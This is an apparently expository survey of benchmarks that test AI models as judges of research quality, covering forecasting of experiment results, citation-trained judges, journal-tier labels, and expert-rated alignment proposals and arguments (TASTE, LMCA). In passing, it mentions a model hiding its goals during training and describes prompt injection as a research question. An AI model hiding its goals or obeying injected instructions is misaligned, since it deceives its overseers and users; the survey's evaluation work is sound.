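*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most informative recent test. Vivalt gave models the preregistered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results first became public after the models' training data ended. Researchers normally write these plans before they have results, so the text should not contain the hindsight that can affect a published abstract.

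Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

| Forecaster | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
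| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is 39% lower than the better simple rule's. Some of the remaining error comes from random variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. After Vivalt adjusted for this on the questions where it was possible, Astra's advantage grew to 55%. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for the simple rule.

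The newer models also predict the size of effects better than GPT-4 did. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the measured effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the share that did was close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. The models gave wider ranges for results that were harder to predict. The improvement over GPT-4 may not be entirely due to better models, because Vivalt used different experiments and asked the models for forecasts directly instead of having them simulate participants.

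Leakage probably does not explain the accuracy. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each study's results and prompted the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the papers in the sample, but some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded. Each model still beat the simple rule after Vivalt removed the best-predicted papers, up to half of the sample.

The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, so the sample is more limited than it looks. Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions for the whole of 2026 and could use only 1,459, mainly because most had no clear match in the published results. Studies with detailed plans may be easier to predict, and models tended to do better on longer plans. Human experts didn't forecast the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models would beat them.

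### When there is no literature to learn from

A model can thus predict experimental results better than experts, partly because it was trained on more published results than any person could read. Luo and colleagues thought their approach might help less in fields that rely on deduction, such as mathematics. The difficulty is more basic in conceptual alignment research. The claim that a powerful model would hide its goals during training, for example, has few comparable cases with known outcomes, so a judge that relies on how such cases usually turn out has little evidence to use.

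A test can hide this weakness. Suppose that in 150 of 200 pairs, the real result is the one earlier studies would lead a reader to expect, and in the other 50 it is a surprise. One judge always picks the expected result. Another works out what the methods should produce and is right 65% of the time on both kinds of pair.

| | Judge that picks the expected result | Judge that reasons from the methods |
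|---|---|---|
| 150 expected results | 150 right | 97.5 right |
| 50 surprising results | 0 right | 32.5 right |
| Score on the test | 75% | 65% |
| Score where no similar studies exist | 50% | 65% |

The first judge scores ten points higher on the test and is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict neuroscience results. The second would be the better choice for a new field, if its reasoning works there. The first judge's habit of picking the expected result becomes a shortcut when the tester treats the score as evidence of skill at judging arguments.

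The same habit could distort funding decisions. Luo and colleagues note that a result a model predicts with high confidence may be only an incremental advance, while one that contradicts the model could be a breakthrough. Vivalt asks what researchers gain from studies whose results are easy to forecast, and suggests more ambitious projects. A judge that favored proposals with predictable results would choose the wrong ones by this standard.

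Testers can find out which kind of judge they have by scoring the surprising results separately. These are, roughly, the results that a small model trained only on earlier literature gets wrong. On BrainBench, the smallest GPT-2 got about 126 of the 200 pairs right, and an average large model got about 163. If the large model got all of those 126 right, it got only 37 of the other 74 right, the same as guessing. If its successes were unrelated to the small model's, it got about 60 of the 74 right. Luo and colleagues released their data and the small models, so a tester could count how many of the 74 each large model got right.

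## Citations: a weaker outcome with far more data

The replication contest had produced 303 outcomes after three rounds, whereas citation counts exist for millions of papers and cost almost nothing to collect. A tester who uses them as labels can therefore have as many pairs as a test needs. Citation counts also exist for theoretical papers, which usually have neither benchmark scores nor replications. But a citation shows only that a later author thought the paper worth mentioning. That author may have relied on the paper, attacked it, or copied the citation from someone else's reference list.

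### What a citation count records

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) notes that researchers in many fields keep citing retracted papers with approval. Highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations after a retraction, so news of a retraction seems to spread better when the paper is well known.

The evidence on whether replicable papers get more citations is mixed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concluded in 2021 that papers get more citations if they fail to replicate than if they succeed. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reexamines the question with a model in which citation rates change over time. It finds either no relation between replication and citations or a positive one, depending on the field.

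Citations do carry some information about quality. Across 34 fields of UK research, citation counts adjusted for field correlate positively with quality scores everywhere, but the correlation ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the better of two randomly chosen papers is also the more cited one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 53% for a correlation of 0.1 and 67% for 0.5. Even a judge that predicted citations perfectly would therefore pick the better paper only 53% to 67% of the time. It would do better on pairs with a large gap in citations, which is a reason to build tests from such pairs.

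### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by expected citations. It cites Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are only loosely analogous to such a verdict, because people who cite a paper may not have assessed it.

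Their papers come from arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints. They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same time. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and the lower count was at least 30% below the higher. Papers with 20 and 28 citations don't qualify, for example, because 20 is only 29% below 28. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

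The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In one example, the judge compared two AI papers from July 2025, one on an optimization algorithm and one on generating training data. It correctly chose the optimization paper, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms stay useful for longer than ways of generating data. This is a sensible forecast of demand, but it doesn't involve checking whether either paper's claims are true.

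The main test, part of a collection called SciJudgeBench, has 1,000 pairs with larger gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. All the scores are swap-consistent. Training raised the score of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. That is only 11 pairs fewer than the trained Qwen3-30B, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the two models are about equally good. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 87.5% against 83.5%.

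These models may have learned in their original training which older papers became famous, so Tong and colleagues built a second test of 904 pairs from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. The trained 30B model scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. On the 194 pairs from September to December, which appeared after the untrained model's release, it scored 81.4%, up from 69.6%, and memorization can't explain that result. However, those papers had been out for only about seven to eleven months, so their citation counts measure early popularity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only much later.

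### From computer science to other fields

To test transfer, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on the computer science pairs alone. The table shows two of these judges beside the versions trained on all the pairs. "Other fields" combines statistics, economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance.

| Swap-consistent accuracy (%) | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields |
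|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Trained on computer science only | 82.7 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Trained on all fields | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 62.5 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| Trained on computer science only | 83.5 | 87.3 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| Trained on all fields | 82.7 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 78.4 |

Both models improved in fields they had not trained on. Training only on computer science pairs gave Qwen3-30B about a third to a half of the gain that full training gave it in the other fields, and gave Qwen2.5-32B all of that gain.

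The most likely explanation is model size. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, while Qwen2.5-32B uses all of them. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model scored 6.7 points lower overall when trained on computer science alone than with full training. The drop was 4.4 points for the 7B model and 0.3 points for the 14B model, and the 32B model's score did not drop.

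It is less clear whether transfer weakens as fields become less alike. The smaller judges fell furthest behind in physics, but physics also supplied most of the training pairs they lacked, so they may have fallen behind because they had less data. The most distant test used 160 pairs from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. On these pairs, the 30B judge trained on all fields scored 70.6%, up from 65.0%, a gain of nine pairs. This score is 12 points below its score on the main test, even though the biology pairs had larger relative gaps in citations. Transfer therefore seems likely to weaken somewhat with distance, but Tong and colleagues tested too few fields to measure how quickly.

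### Journal rank and peer-review scores as labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that citations are a poor label for an editor's decision because they take years to accumulate, depend on the journal and the authors' networks, and don't exist when the editor has to decide. They instead labelled each paper with the rank of the journal that published it, using four tiers. Their models had to name the tier from a short research pitch that left out the results, authors and journal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

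In management, the best fine-tuned model was right 59.2% of the time. Forty-eight editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where the vote wasn't tied. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%.

The leading models were better at ranking than this suggests. Shown the same management pitches in pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the higher-tier one 77.3% of the time, although it named the right tier for only 38.8% of single pitches. The model fine-tuned for management picked correctly in 84.3% of pairs. Much of what fine-tuning adds on the four-tier task may therefore be knowledge of where a field sets the boundaries between tiers.

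Fine-tuned models may also learn which topics appear in which journals. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would do better. But those models had not seen the thousands of pitches labeled by tier from which a model would learn such cues.

Transfer was weaker than on SciJudgeBench. Gong and colleagues tested management-trained models on seven other social sciences. The largest model averaged 37.9% and the smallest 32.4%, while models trained in those fields averaged between 58% and 65%. Here too, model size predicted transfer better than closeness between fields did. The differences between tiers may be more specific to each field than the difference between a highly cited and a rarely cited paper.

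Another weakness of peer-review scores as labels is that reviewers often disagree. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing clear cases from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed submissions whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed most, then paired submissions from the top tenth of each year's ratings with submissions from the bottom tenth.

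The citation-trained 30B judge picked the higher-rated paper in 88.5% of these 611 pairs, up from 76.8% before training. The ratings within a pair differed by a median of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale, so the judge was telling some of the best submissions from some of the worst. Reviewers and funders mostly need help with closer cases.

Citation training also improved predictions of Altmetric scores, which measure attention in places like social media and the news. Accuracy on 599 pairs rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. The judge had evidently learned something that predicts both reviewers' ratings and online attention, which could be quality or the appeal of a timely topic and a well-written abstract.

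### Less favorable results

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), a post on LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to use citations as labels for research taste. Mahajan and colleagues started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, all with at least 20 citations. They removed those outside a narrow topic and ranked the remaining 38 by *citation velocity*, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. They chose this measure because it favors work that other researchers can quickly build on.

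A model then compared short descriptions of the ideas in pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when prompted to maximize citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods barely helped. When Gemini read the papers' full introductions and methods sections, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

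Tong and colleagues gave their judges a much easier task, because their pairs had large citation gaps and the abstracts could include results. *TastyBench* compared ideas on a single topic, without results, and left out papers with few citations. It also used only 38 papers, which gives a correlation a margin of error of about 0.3, so the test could have missed modest skill. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the models did not have superhuman taste, but the study had no human scores for comparison. They also suspect that citation velocity partly reflects access to computing power or the authors' prestige.

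Combining citations with other measures doesn't necessarily give a better label. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 300 papers in six disciplines on a seven-part index. They weighted each part by how well it predicted citations or journal prestige in a set of quantum physics papers, so the index still mostly measures reception. Citations, journal prestige and the size and international spread of the team make up 55% of the index.

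Most of the ten models tested did better when they could look up bibliographic records, but those records include citation counts, journals and authors, which are part of the answer. On the three parts meant to capture novelty and disruption, the models' scores had almost no correlation with the index. Either the models judge novelty badly or the formulas don't measure what a reader would call novel. We can't tell which without expert ratings of the same papers.

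Another possible label is what a field studies next. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a topic's recent papers and propose five ideas, then checked whether papers from the next few months matched any of them. When both models used the same method of summarizing the literature, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of cases and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 94.9%. Qwen's ideas were broader and so easier to match, but Li and colleagues could not say how much of its lead came from this. They stress that a match does not measure an idea's scientific value.

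### One researcher's taste

A citation count combines the choices of many people, but researchers often want different things from a project. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of seven quantum algorithms researchers. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and another 10 for testing.

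The method starts with a general judge that rates proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and depth, and combines the ratings into a preference. It then adjusts the weights to fit one researcher and adds rules for specific situations. The score is swap-consistent and gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. The full method scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best competing approach and 0.479 for GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons placed in its prompt.

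Most of this performance came from the general judge, which scored 0.680 before any adjustment. The adjustment added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 after 15, but it was higher after 13. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn someone's taste.

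Fan and colleagues also replaced their general judge with the citation-trained judge from Tong and colleagues and adjusted it to each researcher in the same way. The score was 0.644, about three comparisons lower than with the general judge. The difference is too small to show that citations are a worse starting point.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single verdict on those pairs can match both. If two people disagree on 30% of pairs, a judge that gives both the same answer can agree with them at most 85% of the time on average. The same limit applies to the expert preferences over safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected. Citations hide such disagreement because they add everyone's choices together, and the largest group has the most influence on the total.

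### Fashion, usefulness and schools of thought

The main objection to citations is that a paper can get them for being fashionable or useful to many people. A new dataset can be cited thousands of times without containing an interesting argument. A decisive criticism of a line of research may get few citations because people stop working on the subject.

Tong and colleagues reply that matching papers by subcategory and date removes the largest differences between fields and periods. They also ran two stricter tests. One used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, subcategory and quarter of the year. The other used 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model. In both tests, training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points. This is good evidence that the judge learned more than which professors and broad topics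 are popular. But two papers on the same broad topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are, and Tong and colleagues concede that their controls cannot remove every bias.

The controls are less informative about how well the judge compares rival schools of thought. Two papers from one professor usually belong to the same school, so the test shows that the judge can compare work within a school, but a funder may also have to choose between schools.

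Suppose a small field has 80 researchers in one school and 20 in another, and each writes one later paper. A mediocre paper from the large school is cited by 30% of that school and by nobody in the small one, so it gets 24 citations. An excellent paper from the small school is cited by 60% of that school and 5% of the large one, so it gets 16. The gap of 8 citations, or 33% of the higher count, is just large enough for the pair to enter the training set of Tong and colleagues, with the mediocre paper labeled as better.

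In a large discipline, rival schools often have their own subcategories, so matching papers by subcategory excludes many pairs that compare one school with another. Conceptual alignment research has no arXiv subcategory, and much of it appears as blog posts that citation databases seldom cover. A judge trained on its citations would have few pairs to learn from, and many of those could reflect the relative size of the schools. Training on other fields avoids this problem, but it helps only if the judge's preferences still make sense in alignment research.

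Agreement with peer reviewers is the best evidence that citation-trained judges recognize some kind of quality. But Tong and colleagues trained their judges mainly on titles and abstracts, and an abstract may state the conclusion of a conceptual argument and leave out the step that fails. A judge trained this way could help researchers decide what to read first, but its high scores are not evidence that it can find a faulty step.

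Tong and colleagues also used a citation-trained judge to reward a second model for proposing promising ideas. They then asked three other language models which ideas would collect more citations. These models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, or 73.0% when the reward came from a judge without citation training. Nobody carried out the ideas. Si and colleagues had found that the apparent advantage of AI-written ideas disappeared once people carried them out.

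Citations may also become a worse label as AI models write more papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose citations from a fixed set of papers on one topic. Models from different companies shared a preference that experts given the same choices did not show, and this preference depended on the papers' titles and abstracts. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess preference. If authors accept such suggestions, a judge trained on future citations will partly learn what other language models tend to cite.

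## Alignment proposals and conceptual arguments rated by experts

The only direct way to find out whether a judge's skill carries over to alignment research is to test the judge on that research. Conceptual alignment work has no outcome labels, so the closest tests use expert opinion instead. Two such tests came out in the summer of 2026. In TASTE, a judge chooses between proposals for AI safety projects. In LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a judge rates arguments about topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety.

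### How TASTE got its labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. In one question, a team's defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, do well in tests, but new kinds of attack still get through in practice. The team wants to know what research would help. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 questions, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, or 135 in total.

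Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them read the proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The researchers had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their scores.

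Baig and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected a shared standard by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people who had discussed the same proposals in a separate pair. Partners therefore could not raise this measure of agreement just by persuading each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
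| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement was 53% before the discussions, about what chance would produce, and 49% afterward. It rose to 68% only when researchers had discussed the proposals and only for preferences they held with strong confidence. Discussion plausibly made confidence more meaningful, because a researcher who still feels sure after hearing a colleague's objections has probably read the proposal properly.

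The 68% comes from 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58. The others agreed with that person's strong preferences 62% of the time, hardly more than the 59% for all of that person's preferences before discussion. Agreement was about 75% for the other six researchers who reported strong confidence.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes, but it is less likely to settle the two largest categories of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of execution.

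A separate exercise lacked these precautions. Researchers compared human-written proposals with model-written ones without discussing them or rating their confidence. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. Labels that noisy would have produced this result even if one kind of proposal was much better.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, had scored the proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence. Agreement was higher when the gap was larger. They also capped how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. One researcher labeled 38 of them and another labeled 27, so 71% of the test's labels are the opinions of two people.

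### What the human score of 77% measures

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and often only the researcher who supplied the label had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated human performance by taking a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with that researcher. Suppose the researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. If one outsider gave A a 3 and another gave B a 2, their scores agree with the label. If both gave a 3, the pair is a tie and is excluded. The outside scores agreed with the label on 77% of the 85 pairs that this method could decide.

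The human agreement rate of about 77% on the full test probably understates human performance somewhat, because a strict researcher may have scored one proposal in a pair and a lenient researcher the other. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals. But the estimate also depends on four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, human agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. Fable 5, the best model, scores 60% on the full test and 62% on those 52 pairs, so it trails people by 17 points on the full test and by about 8 on the subset. Both gaps have wide margins of error.

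A judge could also score above 77%, because that figure measures how often two fallible opinions match, as in the comparison of two human graders on competition proofs. If both opinions are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. This assumes that one proposal in each pair really is better, which is less obvious for research proposals than for proofs.

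### Why most models score near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, each at its highest available reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Only Fable 5 was clearly outside the range the researchers expected from guessing, though by a small margin. Its score is weaker evidence than it seems because it is the best of 19. If 19 judges guessed independently, the best would score 60% or more about half the time.

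There are other signs that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%, when Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time without seeing the alternative. No other model improved in both formats. However, both results come from the same 92 pairs, and 12 points is only 11 pairs. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% when it could see the questions and 61% when it could not. The 69% is hard to explain by luck, even for the best of 19 models, but the overlap between pairs makes it less certain.

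The results also depend on how Baig and colleagues posed the task. In the main test, they asked each model to predict how a particular anonymous researcher had scored the proposals. When they asked the models for their own judgment instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. People who use a research judge will usually want its own opinion, and Fable 5 has no lead on that version of the test.

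Order effects account for some of the poor results. Swapping the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, and Fable 5's by 4. Part of this is randomness, since Qwen's answers moved by 16 points when the same pair was repeated in the same order. The score averages both orders, so a preference for the first position largely cancels out. Even so, models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), probably because they had no stable judgment of which proposal was better.

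Baig and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge each proposal on its merits, because all of the proposals answered their questions well enough. But on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Fable 5 was right on only 31% of the same-question pairs when it was given the question.

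Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs per model, but only to 47%. So the distraction explains why the models did worse than chance, but without it they still did no better than chance. Being swayed by the question may also be less of a fault in practice, where a funder often does want to know whether a project answers it.

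Models also seem to weigh a proposal's qualities differently than researchers do. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important or easier to carry out. The models' opinions about novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no relation to the models' own choices. Those choices mostly followed the models' opinions about importance, which barely predicted the researchers' preferences. Telling a model to favor the more novel proposal might therefore raise its score, but it would make the model a better judge only if the researchers were right to value novelty so highly.

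TASTE tests judges on empirical proposals. Deciding whether an experiment's result would matter for safety takes some conceptual judgment, but none of the pairs requires a judge to find the weak step in a long argument like the one about learned optimization. Researchers could also run the proposed experiments and see which ones produced useful results, as Si and colleagues did with ideas about language models. The arguments in LMCA are closer to conceptual alignment work, and most of them can't be settled by experiment.

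### How LMCA rates an argument

Each item in LMCA pairs a position with an argument against it, called a critique. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* describes an early version with 951 critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
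| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the critique |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would be enough for Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. A critique attacks only X. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%, so the centrality is 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Calculating the probability of Z directly gives the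 same result, since it falls from 75% to 62.5%, a reduction of one sixth.

The overall score starts from this product, and raters adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. The rubric also includes rules for cases where sensible readers might disagree. For instance, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, and a false statement added to a sound refutation lowers correctness but not strength. If a position has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique does worst. A critique that finds a loophole in a proposed alignment technique still gets a high score if the loophole is easy to fix.

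One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only states what someone believes, and could be true whether or not Bertie has any such duty. A second critique is aimed at premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave the second critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

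Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9. It reasoned that premise 1 brings in moral content through the belief it describes, and it praised the critique for noticing this. It recognized that the premise describes a belief, but did not ask whether describing a moral belief commits anyone to a moral claim. The paper calls this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing models a few examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

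### How far the raters agree

LMCA has grown since that paper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now contains 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave about two-thirds of the ratings, covering all but 16 of the critiques. Most critiques have no second rating to check the first against.

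Where ratings overlap, people agree with each other more than models agree with them. The original paper combined the seven scores into a weighted measure of the average distance between two sets of ratings, where 0 means identical. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.208 away.

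A more thorough check used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, and then the group discussed the results for seven to eight hours. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterward they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, and only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

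One of these critiques is of the position that lacking money does not make people less free, because only interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth. Its argument is that both face the same constraint, so it would be strange to call only one of them unfree. Four raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

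The LMCA raters' high agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than the corresponding result in TASTE. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with people who had not taken part in the same discussion. The LMCA raters had all talked to each other, and some may have moved toward the group's view even though they were instructed not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Their ratings before discussion are the better guide to how a new expert would score the same critiques.

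A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cooper and colleagues used the agreement between raters to estimate that this correlation can reach at most about 0.85. If each expert average is the critique's true quality plus unrelated noise, a perfect judge's correlation with the averages is the square root of the share of their variance that reflects quality. A ceiling of 0.85 then means that about 72% (0.85²) of the variance reflects quality and about 28% is noise.

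### What the 2025 models gained from added reasoning

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* came out in July 2026, but its experiments use models from 2025 and earlier. The models choose the better of two critiques of the same position. When a model picks the one humans rated lower, its penalty is the gap between the human scores, so picking a critique rated 0.43 over one rated 0.45 gives a penalty of only 0.02. GPT-5 had the lowest average penalty, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guesses are wrong half the time, so the average gap must be about 0.346. GPT-5's penalty is 23% of that, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 77% when each pair is weighted by its gap.

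The models' ranking as judges of philosophy mostly followed their general ability. Within each company, newer models usually beat older ones and larger models beat smaller ones. Before the experiment, the researchers had reasons to doubt that better models would be better judges. For instance, training a model to please users might make it too agreeable, and safety training might make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

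Added reasoning made much less difference. The paper compares ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the long private reasoning that developers train models to do before they answer. Thinking reduced the penalty in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest change was about 0.015, smaller than the margins of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training does not generalize to conceptual questions.

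That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to improve a judge of alignment research by training it in checkable fields. But the experiment only weakly supports the guess. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without thinking wrote some reasoning before they answered. The comparison shows only that these models gained little from longer, specially trained reasoning. The two best judges, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3-pro, are also reasoning models, and their training may have helped them in ways that wouldn't show up when thinking is turned on or off in another model.

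TASTE is the closest thing to a retest on newer models. Fable 5 gained 12 points in both formats, which suggests that longer reasoning can now help with judgments that have no answer key. The other models didn't gain consistently, so such gains don't seem common yet. TASTE and LMCA require different skills, though, and Fable 5 might gain more or less from reasoning about a philosophical argument than about a research proposal. A proper retest would run the 2026 models on LMCA at several levels of effort. Cooper and colleagues ran them only at maximum effort, so their scores can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

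### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA and two smaller tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each. The index runs from 0, the score for random guessing, to 100, the highest possible score on all three tests.

ACCoRD, one of the smaller tests, checks whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, one copy of a model estimates the probability of A, and another copy estimates the probability that A and B are both true. The second estimate should not be higher than the first. The test contains almost 14,000 constraints of this kind, and the index uses the 567 that people checked by hand.

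ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent, without relying on anyone's opinion about which are correct. If a model gives A and B together a higher probability than A alone, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which, so failing the test is good evidence against a judge. Passing it is only weak evidence in the judge's favor, because a model could give coherent probabilities to every claim about deceptive AI and still be wrong about most of them.

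The third test, DTBench, covers decision theory, particularly problems where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two copies of a model facing the same choice will probably make the same decision. Epoch AI describes the 407 scored questions as having objectively correct answers, and a second expert checked all of them. Another 130 unscored questions are used to record which choices a model recommends in cases where decision theorists disagree. DTBench is a proxy domain within a conceptual field, since it scores only the questions that have an answer key. Fable 5 got 98% right, so the test no longer separates the best models.

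In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 91:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

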